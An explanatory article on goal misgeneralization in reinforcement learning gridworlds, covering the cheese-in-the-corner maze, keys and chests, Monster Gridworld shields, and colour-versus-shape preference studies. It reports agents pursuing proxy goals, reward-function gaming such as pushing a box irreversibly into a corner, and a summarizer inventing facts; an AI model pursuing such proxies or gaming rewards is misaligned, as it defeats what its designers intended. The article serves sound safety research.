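# Proxy goals learned by reinforcement learning agents in gridworlds, and how to detect them

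## What it means for a gridworld agent to learn a proxy

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Usually the reward is the agent's only indication of what the task is, so it can learn the wrong one. For example, if the rewarded object is always in the same corner during training, the agent can get a perfect score by learning to go to that corner. If the object is then moved, the agent may still go to the corner, as skilfully as before, even though the object is no longer there.

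Going to the corner is a *proxy goal* here because it calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, but not in all situations. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Much of the experimental work on it uses gridworlds, environments so simple that a researcher can work out the best behaviour and how far the agent fell short of it.

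### Levels, rewards and training

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a gridworld as a board of cells, like a chessboard. The agent occupies one cell and can step to any of the four adjacent cells unless a wall is in the way. A *level* is one layout of walls, object positions and starting cell, and an *episode* is one run through a level.

At each step, the agent receives an *observation*, whose contents vary between studies. The agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) receive a 128×128-pixel colour image of an 8×8 maze. Those in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) receive a stack of 15×15 grids of yes-or-no values. The *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action, here usually a neural network that outputs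 a probability for each move.

An agent's score for an episode is its *discounted return*, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ the reward for the second, and the discount γ is a number somewhat below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 1 to the return if it comes on the first move but only 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 if it comes on the eighth, so the agent scores higher by taking a shorter route to the same reward. Brown and Young also give their agents a reward of −0.1 for every step that does not reach the goal, which also favors short routes.

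Most of the studies train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* is a second estimator that predicts how much discounted reward is still to come. The two often share most of their network. The agent plays a batch of episodes, and for each action the algorithm computes an *advantage*, A, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

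Several rounds of updates on one batch can change the policy so much that it performs badly. PPO therefore tracks the ratio r between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximizes the average of min(r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A), where "clip" keeps the ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε, and ε is typically 0.2. If the agent gave a move a probability of 0.25 and the move turned out well, raising that probability above 0.30 doesn't increase the objective any further. If the move turned out badly, the same is true of lowering the probability below 0.20.

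This formula doesn't refer to cheese or corners. The algorithm works on observations, actions and rewards, and as long as the cheese is in the corner, an agent gets the same rewards whether it heads for the cheese or the corner. The critic also learns from those rewards, so it can learn its own proxy. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) found an actor and critic that had learned different proxies.

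### Cheese or corner: a worked example

An agent starts in the bottom left cell of a 5×5 grid with no inner walls, and a piece of cheese lies in the top right corner. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it reaches the cheese and no other reward. The discount factor is 0.9, and every episode lasts twenty steps whether or not the agent has reached the cheese. One possible agent takes a shortest route to the cheese, while another takes a shortest route to the top right corner and stays there.

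Both need four moves up and four to the right. The reward arrives on the eighth move, so both earn 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478, the maximum possible in this level. Repeating the level any number of times would not distinguish them.

If the cheese is moved to the bottom right, the cheese-seeker reaches it in four moves and earns 0.9³ = 0.729. The corner-seeker's reward depends on which route it takes to its corner, a choice that made no difference in training. If it goes up first and then along the top, it never touches the cheese and earns 0. If it goes right first, it happens to cross the cheese on its fourth move and also earns 0.729 before continuing to its corner.

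| Level | Cheese-seeker | Corner-seeker, up first | Corner-seeker, right first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start bottom left, cheese top right | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.478 |
| Start bottom left, cheese bottom right | 0.729 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Start in the centre, cheese bottom left | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |

A perfect training score is therefore very weak evidence about which goal an agent has learned, and one successful test is not conclusive either. For example, suppose the agent starts at the bottom left and the cheese is in the centre. A corner-seeker that picks at random among the shortest routes to the top right will collect the cheese slightly more than half the time, because 36 of the 70 routes pass through the centre cell. The test in the last row of the table is much better, because no shortest route from the centre to the top right goes near the bottom left.

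Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. They call it "possibly" distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy misses some of the true reward. The level with the cheese in the bottom right is possibly distinguishing, even though one corner-seeker misses no reward there. An agent's *regret* in a level is how much less reward it gets than the best possible policy. In this level, regret is 0.729 for the corner-seeker that goes up first and zero for the one that goes right.

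Failing the test is also ambiguous. An agent that has memorized "up four times, right four times" would earn 0.478 in training and 0 when the cheese moves to the bottom right, just like the corner-seeker that goes up first. Changing the starting cell would not expose the memorized route, because a move into the edge of the board leaves the agent where it is, so those eight moves end in the top right corner from any cell of an open 5×5 grid. Apart from some wasted moves into the edge, the agent would look as if it had a goal. Only an inner wall on its route would show that it cannot get around one.

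*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a proof of a more general version of the cheese example. Suppose two goals have exactly the same best policies throughout training but diverge sharply somewhere else. If a training process guarantees only a capable agent with the best training score, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal. The proof shows that this can happen, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

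### Four failures that are easy to confuse

An agent that walks to an empty corner has gone wrong, but the walk alone does not tell an observer what went wrong.

The simplest explanation is a *wrong reward function*. Perhaps the designer wanted the agent to fetch cheese but rewarded it for standing in the top right corner. An agent that goes there is then doing what it was rewarded for. Leike and colleagues built several gridworlds around such mismatches, each with a visible reward and a hidden performance function that also counts what the designer cares about. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal, and pushing it down into a corner, where nobody can get it out, is quicker than pushing it aside. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the quick route scores 45 on the visible reward but only 35 on the hidden function, while the careful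 route scores 43 on both. An agent that maximizes reward will push the box into the corner every time, and more training will only make it do so more reliably.

In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) contrast this in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* with specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest telling the two apart by checking the agent's reward in the new level. An agent with a wrong reward function behaves badly but still scores well, whereas one whose goal has misgeneralized scores badly on the reward that trained it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the terms goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation.

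A low score may also be a *capability failure*, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible. Leike and colleagues' scheme does not separate this from competent pursuit of the wrong goal. It classes problems as "specification" when the reward and the hidden measure differ and "robustness" when they agree, so an agent that goes to the wrong corner and one that jitters in place both fall under robustness. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) still uses this scheme. The two failures need different remedies and carry different risks, since a competent agent with the wrong goal can do things that a confused one could not.

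Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, illustrate the difference between losing a capability and pursuing the wrong goal. Their agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and has learned to follow an expert partner. When they flip its view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralization. When they swap the expert for a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent shows goal misgeneralization, because it skilfully follows that partner around every obstacle while collecting negative reward.

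Definitions of goal misgeneralization differ in how much competence they require. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent act in a goal-directed way and earn little reward. Shah and colleagues also require that it still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, and they provisionally count an ability as present if a little further tuning brings it out. The two definitions can disagree about an agent that goes to the corner instead of the cheese. If its network never learned to recognize cheese, because it never had to, then learning to fetch it might take a good deal of retraining, and the stricter definition would count the trip to the corner as a capability failure. Few experiments on small grids would detect the difference, but going to the corner is not quite enough to show goal misgeneralization.

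The remaining case is a *shortcut in the policy*, a rule for choosing moves that happens to work on the levels or routes the agent knows, such as the memorized "up four, right four". Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish shortcut policies from goal misgeneralization, which they say concerns shortcut reward functions. A well-studied family of shortcut policies arises when an agent's own settled routine makes some observation look informative. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this policy confounding, and *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes the resulting habits as effective only along the paths the agent usually takes.

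Papers sometimes blur the distinction between goal misgeneralization and capability failure. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents a case study in MiniGrid, a widely used collection of gridworlds. In the training level, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava is always in the same place. The policy is a decision tree, so a person can read it directly and see that the agent keeps an empty cell on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and does not step into lava. That solves the training level, but when the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They call this goal misgeneralization, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats the description. But an agent that gets stuck is not competently pursuing any goal, so on either of the 2022 definitions this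 looks like a shortcut policy that ended in a capability failure. The study is therefore weak evidence about goals, though it is good evidence that people can detect a shortcut by reading a policy before anyone tests it.

The border between a rule and a goal is blurry. "Follow the wall" and "go to the corner" differ mainly in how many changes to the level they survive, and a rule that survives enough of them is hard to tell from a goal. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent trained on levels that are too alike tends to memorize moves. It needs varied levels to become robustly competent, and a proxy that stays reliable across them, before it can misgeneralize a goal. Training only on the single level of the 5×5 example would therefore be a poor way to produce an agent that really seeks the corner. Varying the walls and the start while leaving the cheese in place would work better.

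### Where the idea came from

People had discussed these worries informally since at least 2016. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) analysed the case in which a trained model is itself an optimizer that searches for ways to achieve some objective of its own. Langosco and colleagues credit that paper and a forum post by Vladimir Mikulik as perhaps the first to explicitly distinguish failures of capability from failures of goal.

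Proposals for experiments followed within months. Evan Hubinger's list *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* suggested looking for situations where a model competently pursues a proxy outside its training conditions, partly to learn which proxies models tend to pursue. In September 2019, in another post on an AI safety research forum, Hubinger proposed training an agent in a maze where a green arrow marks the exit. The test would enlarge the maze and move the arrow away from the exit, to see which of the two the agent heads for. That same month, Matthew Barnett proposed a maze of keys and chests, in which the agent is rewarded only for opening chests and each chest uses up a key. Keys are scarce in training, so collecting every key works well. In the test, keys are plentiful, and an agent that has learned to pursue keys will waste time collecting them.

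Hubinger thought such an agent would have to do some internal search, since otherwise it would have no objective that could fail to generalize. Rohin Shah disagreed at the time, and the later definitions match his view. Shah and colleagues require only that the behaviour be consistent with a goal, whether or not the network represents one, and Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization can occur without learned search.

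Langosco and colleagues implemented both proposals as experiments, using a piece of cheese instead of the arrow. An early version of their paper used the term "objective robustness failure". They later adopted Shah's suggestion, "goal misgeneralization", partly to avoid confusion with wrong reward functions.

### Why the grids are small

A researcher can list every level in the 5×5 example. The agent can start in any of 25 cells and the cheese can be in any of the other 24, which makes 600 levels. In 24 of them, the cheese is in the top right corner. In another 12, the agent starts on the top or right edge with the cheese directly between it and the corner, so a corner-seeker must collect the cheese on the way. The remaining 564 levels are distinguishing. After training an agent on this grid, a researcher can run it in all 600 levels and plot exactly where it loses reward.

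The best policy is just as easy to compute by value iteration, which the interactive page *Gridworld* demonstrates on a 5×5 grid from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook. The method starts every cell at a value of zero. It then repeatedly replaces each cell's value with the highest total available from any move, where the total is the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of the cell the move leads to. With the cheese in the top right, its two neighbours get a value of 1 on the first sweep, the cells two steps away get 0.9 on the second, and the bottom left cell gets 0.478 on the eighth. The best policy is to step onto the cheese if it is adjacent, and otherwise to step to the neighbour with the highest value.

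Listing every level quickly becomes impractical. If each of the other 23 cells can be a wall or not, the 600 levels become about five billion. But finding the best policy for any single level still takes little compute, even in larger grids. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a graph algorithm to find the exact maximum return of each level in their 15×15 mazes, so they can measure regret against the true optimum.

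Leike and colleagues also favour simple environments because they make the learning problem easy and limit the stray factors that can muddy the result. They suggest treating gridworlds as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a gridworld is unlikely to behave safely in a more complicated setting. Passing the check does not show that the algorithm would be safe elsewhere. In 2019, before anyone had run the experiments, Hubinger argued that if a researcher builds two rewards to be identical in training, nobody should be very surprised when the agent follows the wrong one. He wanted environments natural enough to show that the problem is not an artefact of the design. A small grid with a planted cue cannot show that, but it is much better suited to finding out which cue an agent picks up and how many distinguishing levels it takes to change that.

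## Experiments that build a proxy into the training levels

Participants in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, took up proposals by Hubinger and Barnett and ran the first experiments to show agents competently pursuing a planted proxy. Koch, Langosco and colleagues published the results in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and Langosco and colleagues published an extended version in 2022.

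The environments are modified versions of games from Procgen, a collection of simple arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. The agents observe the screen as pixels and learn by PPO. Each agent usually trained on 100,000 levels, far too many to solve by memorizing routes. Training usually lasted 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

### Cheese that never moves

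Procgen's maze game normally puts the cheese in a random place. Koch and colleagues changed the training version so that the cheese was always in the top right corner, while the walls differed from level to level. The game lays out the walls with Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every cell walled off and removes walls in random order, skipping any wall whose removal would open a second route between two cells. So the finished maze has exactly one route between any two cells. This makes the results easier to interpret than in the open 5×5 grid, because an agent heading for the corner has only one direct route and reaches the cheese only if the cheese is on it.

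In the test, the trained agent played the original game, where the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. It ignored the cheese and went to the top right corner, as it had in training. It could still solve mazes, but it earned little reward.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained on larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but the proxy weakened only gradually.

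One likely reason is that placing the cheese in a region around the corner preserves much of the original correlation. An agent can still head for the top right first and start looking for cheese when it gets close. The discount factor in these experiments was 0.999, so a ten-step detour reduces the value of the reward by only about 1%.

Another kind of change is to mix in some training levels where the reward can be anywhere. In CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs from left to right towards a coin, making 2% of the levels like this prevented most of the failures. The corner proxy seems harder to prevent. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the corner maze, ordinary training kept producing agents that sought the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the levels.

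### Keys that open nothing

In Keys and Chests, their version of Barnett's proposal, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels with twice as many chests as keys and tested them on levels with twice as many keys as chests. For example, a training level might have three keys and six chests, and a test level six keys and three chests. Each chest uses up a key, so the agent can open at most three chests in either level, but in the test level three of the keys are useless.

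The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and its average reward was much lower than in training. The game displays the agent's collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those keys while chests remained unopened.

Keys became so attractive to the agent because chests were plentiful in the training levels. An agent with a key would soon come across a chest, so its expected reward rose as soon as it picked up a key. The critic learned to predict that rise, and PPO then made the moves that led to the key more likely. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the proxy was also easier to learn because it is less sparse than the real goal, meaning that the agent gets to act on it more often. The agent never learned that a key can be worthless, because there was always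 a chest to open.

Koch and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The behaviour also fits the goal of collecting every key before opening the chests. Either goal would explain the distraction, since the keys on display look like uncollected keys. An agent stuck trying to reach them is no longer acting competently, so those episodes are partly capability failures, but they are also good evidence that the agent is drawn to anything that looks like a key.

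The two descriptions imply different losses of reward. If the agent only postponed opening the chests, it would lose little, because with a discount of 0.999 a twenty-step detour lowers the value of a chest by about 2%. The large drop in reward suggests that the agent often left chests unopened, unless the test levels also had fewer chests it could open.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

Shah and colleagues produced a proxy without rearranging the level at all. They changed only how long the episode lasts.

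The Monster Gridworld is a 14×14 board that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects. The monsters chase the agent, and it loses 1 point each time it collides with one, unless it is carrying a shield. In that case, the monster and the shield both disappear. The agent can carry up to ten shields but gets no points for picking them up. It sees the whole board and how many shields it has. The best policy is to concentrate on collecting shields while there are monsters, and apples once there are none.

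Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten training runs for each length and at least three billion steps per run. They discarded the best and worst run for each length and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps.

| Length of training episodes | Behaviour in 200-step tests |
|---|---|
| 25 steps | More shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents; many extra shields after the monsters are gone |
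| 100 steps | Almost identical to the 200-step agents |
| 200 steps | Shields early on; after the monsters are gone, about as many shields as an agent moving at random |

The 25-step agents overvalued shields because at least one monster almost always remains during the first 25 steps. A shield then saves the agent a point at the next collision and removes a monster that could have struck again, so it can be worth more than an apple. An agent that always prefers shields will therefore behave almost identically in training to one that prefers them only while monsters remain.

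After about 25 steps, a trained agent has often destroyed all the monsters, which makes shields useless. Agents trained on 25-step episodes had rarely been in that situation. A 100-step episode usually includes a period without monsters, when every trip to a shield delays the next apple, so agents trained on the longer episodes learned to stop collecting shields once the monsters were gone.

Shah and colleagues point out that the 25-step agents had some evidence about the real goal, because they had earned points for apples and never for picking up a shield. But agents with the wrong preference still scored well in training, so the preference persisted.

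The 25-step agent failed only partially. Shah and colleagues write that it does not switch completely to apples, which implies that it switches to some extent. They place its goal in the middle of a spectrum from always preferring shields to preferring them only when monsters are present.

A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, lists several goals that would have worked in the short episodes, including "collect shields and apples", "collect shields while monsters exist, and collect apples" and "collect exactly five shields, then apples". The post suggests that training tends to find the simplest workable goal, because a simple goal constrains fewer of the network's parameters, so more parameter settings produce it. The post presents this as a guess and includes no experiments. The guess fits the results only loosely, since an agent that collected shields and apples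 would have no reason to change its behaviour when the monsters disappeared.

Tree Gridworld, a companion experiment, shows a similar problem in an agent that never stops learning. Shah and colleagues put the agent on a 10×10 board with ten trees and gave it 1 point for each tree it chopped. When n trees are standing, the chance that a new one appears is 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11), with a minimum of one in a million that applies only when no trees are left. The chance is about 29% with nine trees and 9% with one.

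At first the agent was so clumsy that trees were nearly always plentiful, and getting better at chopping always increased its reward. When it became skilled, it usually chopped down every tree and then received almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer were standing. In other runs, Shah and colleagues set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, and the agent never recovered.

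### Types of proxy

These experiments produced proxies of different types, and a different change to the level or episode exposes each of them.

| Type of proxy | Example | Why it works in training | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place | The top right corner of a maze | The cheese is always there | Cheese somewhere else |
| A direction | Moving right in CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | A coin the agent can run past |
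| A means to the goal | Keys | There is a chest for every key | More keys than chests |
| A preference suited to the early phase | Shields before apples | Monsters are still around | A longer episode |

Koch and colleagues put the maze and CoinRun in one category, in which a simple rule about actions, such as "move right", replaces the goal. This describes CoinRun well, where the agent keeps moving right, even through the end wall if it can. It is less convincing for the maze, where the only route to the top right corner may lead left or down for a while. An agent that just favoured moving up and right would get stuck in dead ends, so to reach the corner reliably, it has to find a route to a particular place. In an open grid, moving up and right always leads to the corner, so it is much harder to tell whether the agent is following a rule about actions or heading for a particular place.

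Koch and colleagues also have a category for goals the agent could recognize by more than one visual feature, such as a yellow gem it might identify by colour or shape.

Unlike corners, keys and shields are useful. The corner matters only because the experimenters put the cheese there, and they can break the connection by moving it. The agent needs keys to open chests, so a designer would not want it to ignore them. Its mistake is to value them when they no longer help. Koch and colleagues compare this with human evolution, in which a taste for high-calorie food helped people survive when food was scarce but now often leads to obesity. They expect such proxies to be common in complex tasks, which usually have many intermediate goals that are easier to predict or come up more often than the final reward.

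### Two necessary conditions

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to build robust skills and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training. The failure shows only if the two goals require different behavior in the test.

Early versions of Monster Gridworld show what happens when one of the conditions is missing. Rohin Shah described them from memory in a reply about the work announced in *more examples of goal misgeneralization*. In one version, the agent learned to run away from the monsters and didn't bother with shields, so collecting shields was not a useful proxy. The researchers fixed this by making the monsters faster, and in the published version each monster has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn. In another version, the agent seemed to wander somewhat randomly and lacked the skill to pursue any goal competently.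 Shah thought the apples and shields might have been so close together that planning a path had little benefit.

Even when both conditions hold, the agent may learn the intended goal. Koch and colleagues consider the conditions very easy to meet, since almost every real-world problem requires varied training and proxies are common in complex environments. They think the goal the agent learns depends mostly on the learning system's *inductive bias*, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

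They list some factors that should make an agent more likely to learn a proxy instead of the true goal, drawing on Hubinger and colleagues' earlier analysis. A proxy has an advantage if it is simpler than the true goal, if it comes up more often, or if it is easy to predict and the true reward is hard to predict without it. In the last case, a larger network may do better because it can model the reward directly. The maze and keys experiments plausibly illustrate these factors, but they did not vary the factors separately, so they cannot show how much each one matters.

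There is better evidence that some proxies are stronger than others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also built a maze in which the cheese usually sits on a dish, so that going to the dish works as a proxy. Separating the cheese from the dish in about 1% of levels was enough to prevent goal misgeneralization, compared with about 10% for the corner proxy. Both proxies were reliable in the remaining levels, so the correlation alone cannot explain the difference. Brown and Young likewise find that agents generalize from some features of a goal object more readily than from others. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that shortcuts in tool-using language-model agents depend on the agent's competence and on how well the cue fits the tool, and that they largely disappear when the correlation falls below about 80%.

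### Did the experimenters simply plant the result?

A natural objection is that these agents never had a fair chance, because the experimenters made the proxy reliable during training and then changed the environment. In the discussion *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, one reader argued that an agent that can't adapt to a sudden change will of course fail, and that the examples looked like failures of capability rather than alignment.

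The claim about capability is hard to accept for the main results, because the maze agent still found its way through unfamiliar mazes and the 25-step agent still collected shields efficiently. The complaint about fairness is stronger. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to recognize the coin as the goal when training never distinguished it from the end of the level. They answer that this is exactly the problem, because a correct reward function can still leave the goal undetermined. This is a good argument that goal misgeneralization can happen, but it does not show how often it happens when nobody is trying to produce it.

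Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display the problem, so the examples provide little information about how likely it is. The published examples are also a selection, since Rohin Shah said in the same reply about Monster Gridworld that the team tried many other ideas that were never good enough to include. One idea was that a language model that summarized news articles might learn to value stating facts, and then invent some when it summarized essays that contained none. Shah recalled that the model did sometimes make up facts, but that overall its behaviour seemed odd rather than like competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

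However, the experimenters did not add all of these correlations on purpose. CoinRun puts the coin at the right-hand end by default, so they only had to move it for the test. The agent that followed its partner to the coloured spheres in the wrong order also came from an existing project, and Shah said this example arose without any coaxing.

The video game Pong contains another correlation that researchers did not plant. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) explains that the game moves the opponent's paddle to line up with the ball, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the paddle's. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) measured both heights every ten frames over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6%. A trained agent that easily beat the opponent in the normal game could not return the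 ball when the researchers hid the opponent.

Pong is better evidence about shortcuts than about goals, because an agent that misses the ball is not competently pursuing something else. It still shows that ordinary games contain nearly perfect correlations and that agents come to depend on them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) similarly reports that agents often succeed through spurious correlations or shallow rules of thumb.

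To find out how common goal misgeneralization is, researchers would need to start from ordinary training environments rather than from a proxy they already have in mind. Shah and colleagues suggest varying features at test time that never changed during training, and measuring what fraction lead the agent to pursue the wrong goal.

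## Which of several cues the agent comes to pursue

If two cues predict the reward equally well in training, the reward does not determine which one the agent comes to pursue. Langosco and colleagues compared colour and shape by training an agent in mazes where the rewarded object was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The agent could recognize this goal by colour, by shape or by both. They then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the only way to the gem led through the red line.

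This is goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines, but not if the designer wanted it to collect yellow things. The training rewards fit both goals.

### What the maze agent could see

The agent's apparent preference for colour over shape may arise partly because it can't see the red line in many levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the agent receives a 64×64 copy of the 512×512 image that a person sees. In this copy, a cell of the largest mazes is only two or three pixels wide. When they checked 100 levels, the red line had vanished from the agent's view in about half of them, and the gem in about a fifth.

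They therefore built a simpler version, with 5×5 mazes, pure colours and shapes that survive the shrinking. The mazes have no dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. Training took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents. The first hundred differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Most of these agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the vanishing line did not fully explain the preference.

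When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, however, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. A simple preference for yellow would not easily explain this change, since green is no more yellow than red is. The likely reason is that the network receives a colour image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both. If it relies on the red grid, it can detect the yellow gem but not the green line. If it relies on the green grid, it can detect both, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think these are the agents that chose the green line. They presumably chose it for its shape.

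To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another hundred agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. This is good evidence that the colour grid matters, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. They also trained a hundred agents to reach a red line on black, which is visible in only one grid, and expected no misgeneralization. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents also split about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

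The same training procedure can produce agents with opposite preferences, and some preferences are very rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trained five or ten agents would almost certainly have missed this preference.

### Shape over colour, and the influence of earlier goals

Brown and Young varied the goals and the order of training instead of the seed. In their 8×8 mazes, each cell had a 20% chance of being a wall, and they discarded any maze with an unreachable cell. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object, and the episode ended when it did so or after 200 steps.

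Brown and Young trained one agent for 3 million steps on each of twelve goal objects, which could be black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue in this stage because red and blue each occupy one colour grid, so blue goals should give mirror-image results. This produced 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents. For a later analysis, they trained 190 more with a distractor in the maze, an object that has no effect on reward, for a total of 298.

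The tests added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

The agents never had to choose between two rewarding objects during training, so their preferences might have been inconsistent. To test this, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one object over the other. No set of scores could fit an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to pluses and pluses to crosses. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.73% of the unseen pairs. This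 suggests that the agents' preferences were fairly consistent, and the scores can also help to detect a proxy.

On average, shape influenced the choices more than colour did. The cross was the strongest feature and black the weakest, which makes sense because the walls are also black. Agents trained on black objects chose by shape rather than colour. But not every agent favoured shape. The agent trained on a red cross pursued crosses much more than red things, whereas the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. The averages come from few training runs, since each shape was the goal of only three one-stage agents and each colour the goal of four.

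Agents trained in two stages kept preferences from the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to pursue crosses, but it kept a strong preference for blue things and for diamonds. Across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in comparable agents that had never trained on them.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and limited its preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained on the red cross from the start. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the agent's final preferences. When the goals had no feature in common, Brown and Young found no strong effect of order.

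### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices using only a description of its training. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training changes those numbers.

The method describes an object by a list φ with one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes, set to 1 for the object's own colour and shape and 0 for the rest. The object's value is v = φ·Sw, where S is a 10×10 *saliency matrix*. The product Sw gives each feature a value, and the object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. The diagonal entries of S make some features gain value faster than others. The off-diagonal entries allow training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another.

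The predicted probability of each outcome is proportional to e raised to its value, and reaching neither object has a value of 0. With one object in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ), where v is the object's value.

To simulate a stage of training, the method adjusts w step by step to increase p for the training goal. It also adds a bonus for randomness, weighted by a number τ, because real agents never become perfectly reliable. Without a distractor, each step is proportional to

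(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ.

The direction of the step, Sᵀφ, is the same throughout the stage, and the steps shrink to zero as v reaches 1/τ. The settings of w that give the goal a value of 1/τ form a plane (in ten dimensions, a hyperplane). If training runs to completion, w is projected onto that plane, meaning it moves straight to the nearest point on it. The next stage starts from that point and projects it onto the plane for the new goal.

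Suppose there are two features, red with a salience of 1 and cross with a salience of 2. Neither affects the other, τ is 0.5, and both latent numbers, w₁ for red and w₂ for cross, start at 0. Red is worth w₁ and cross is worth 2w₂. Training on a red cross has to bring the sum of these values to 1/τ = 2, so the "plane" is the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. The nearest point to the start is (0.4, 0.8), which makes red worth 0.4 and cross worth 1.6. Cross has twice the salience of red but ends up with four times the value, because salience affects both how far the latent number moves and how much each unit of it is worth.

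Adding a diamond with a salience of 1 makes it possible to compare different training histories.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

In the third row, the red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Its value only has to rise by 1 more, so cross gains half as much value as it would have from a fresh start. The second stage doesn't change diamond's value.

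These differences can reverse which object an agent prefers. Offered a blue cross and a red ring, the agent in the first row should take the cross 67% of the time and the ring 20%. The agent in the third row should take the cross 34% of the time and the ring 51%, though both agents finished training on red crosses.

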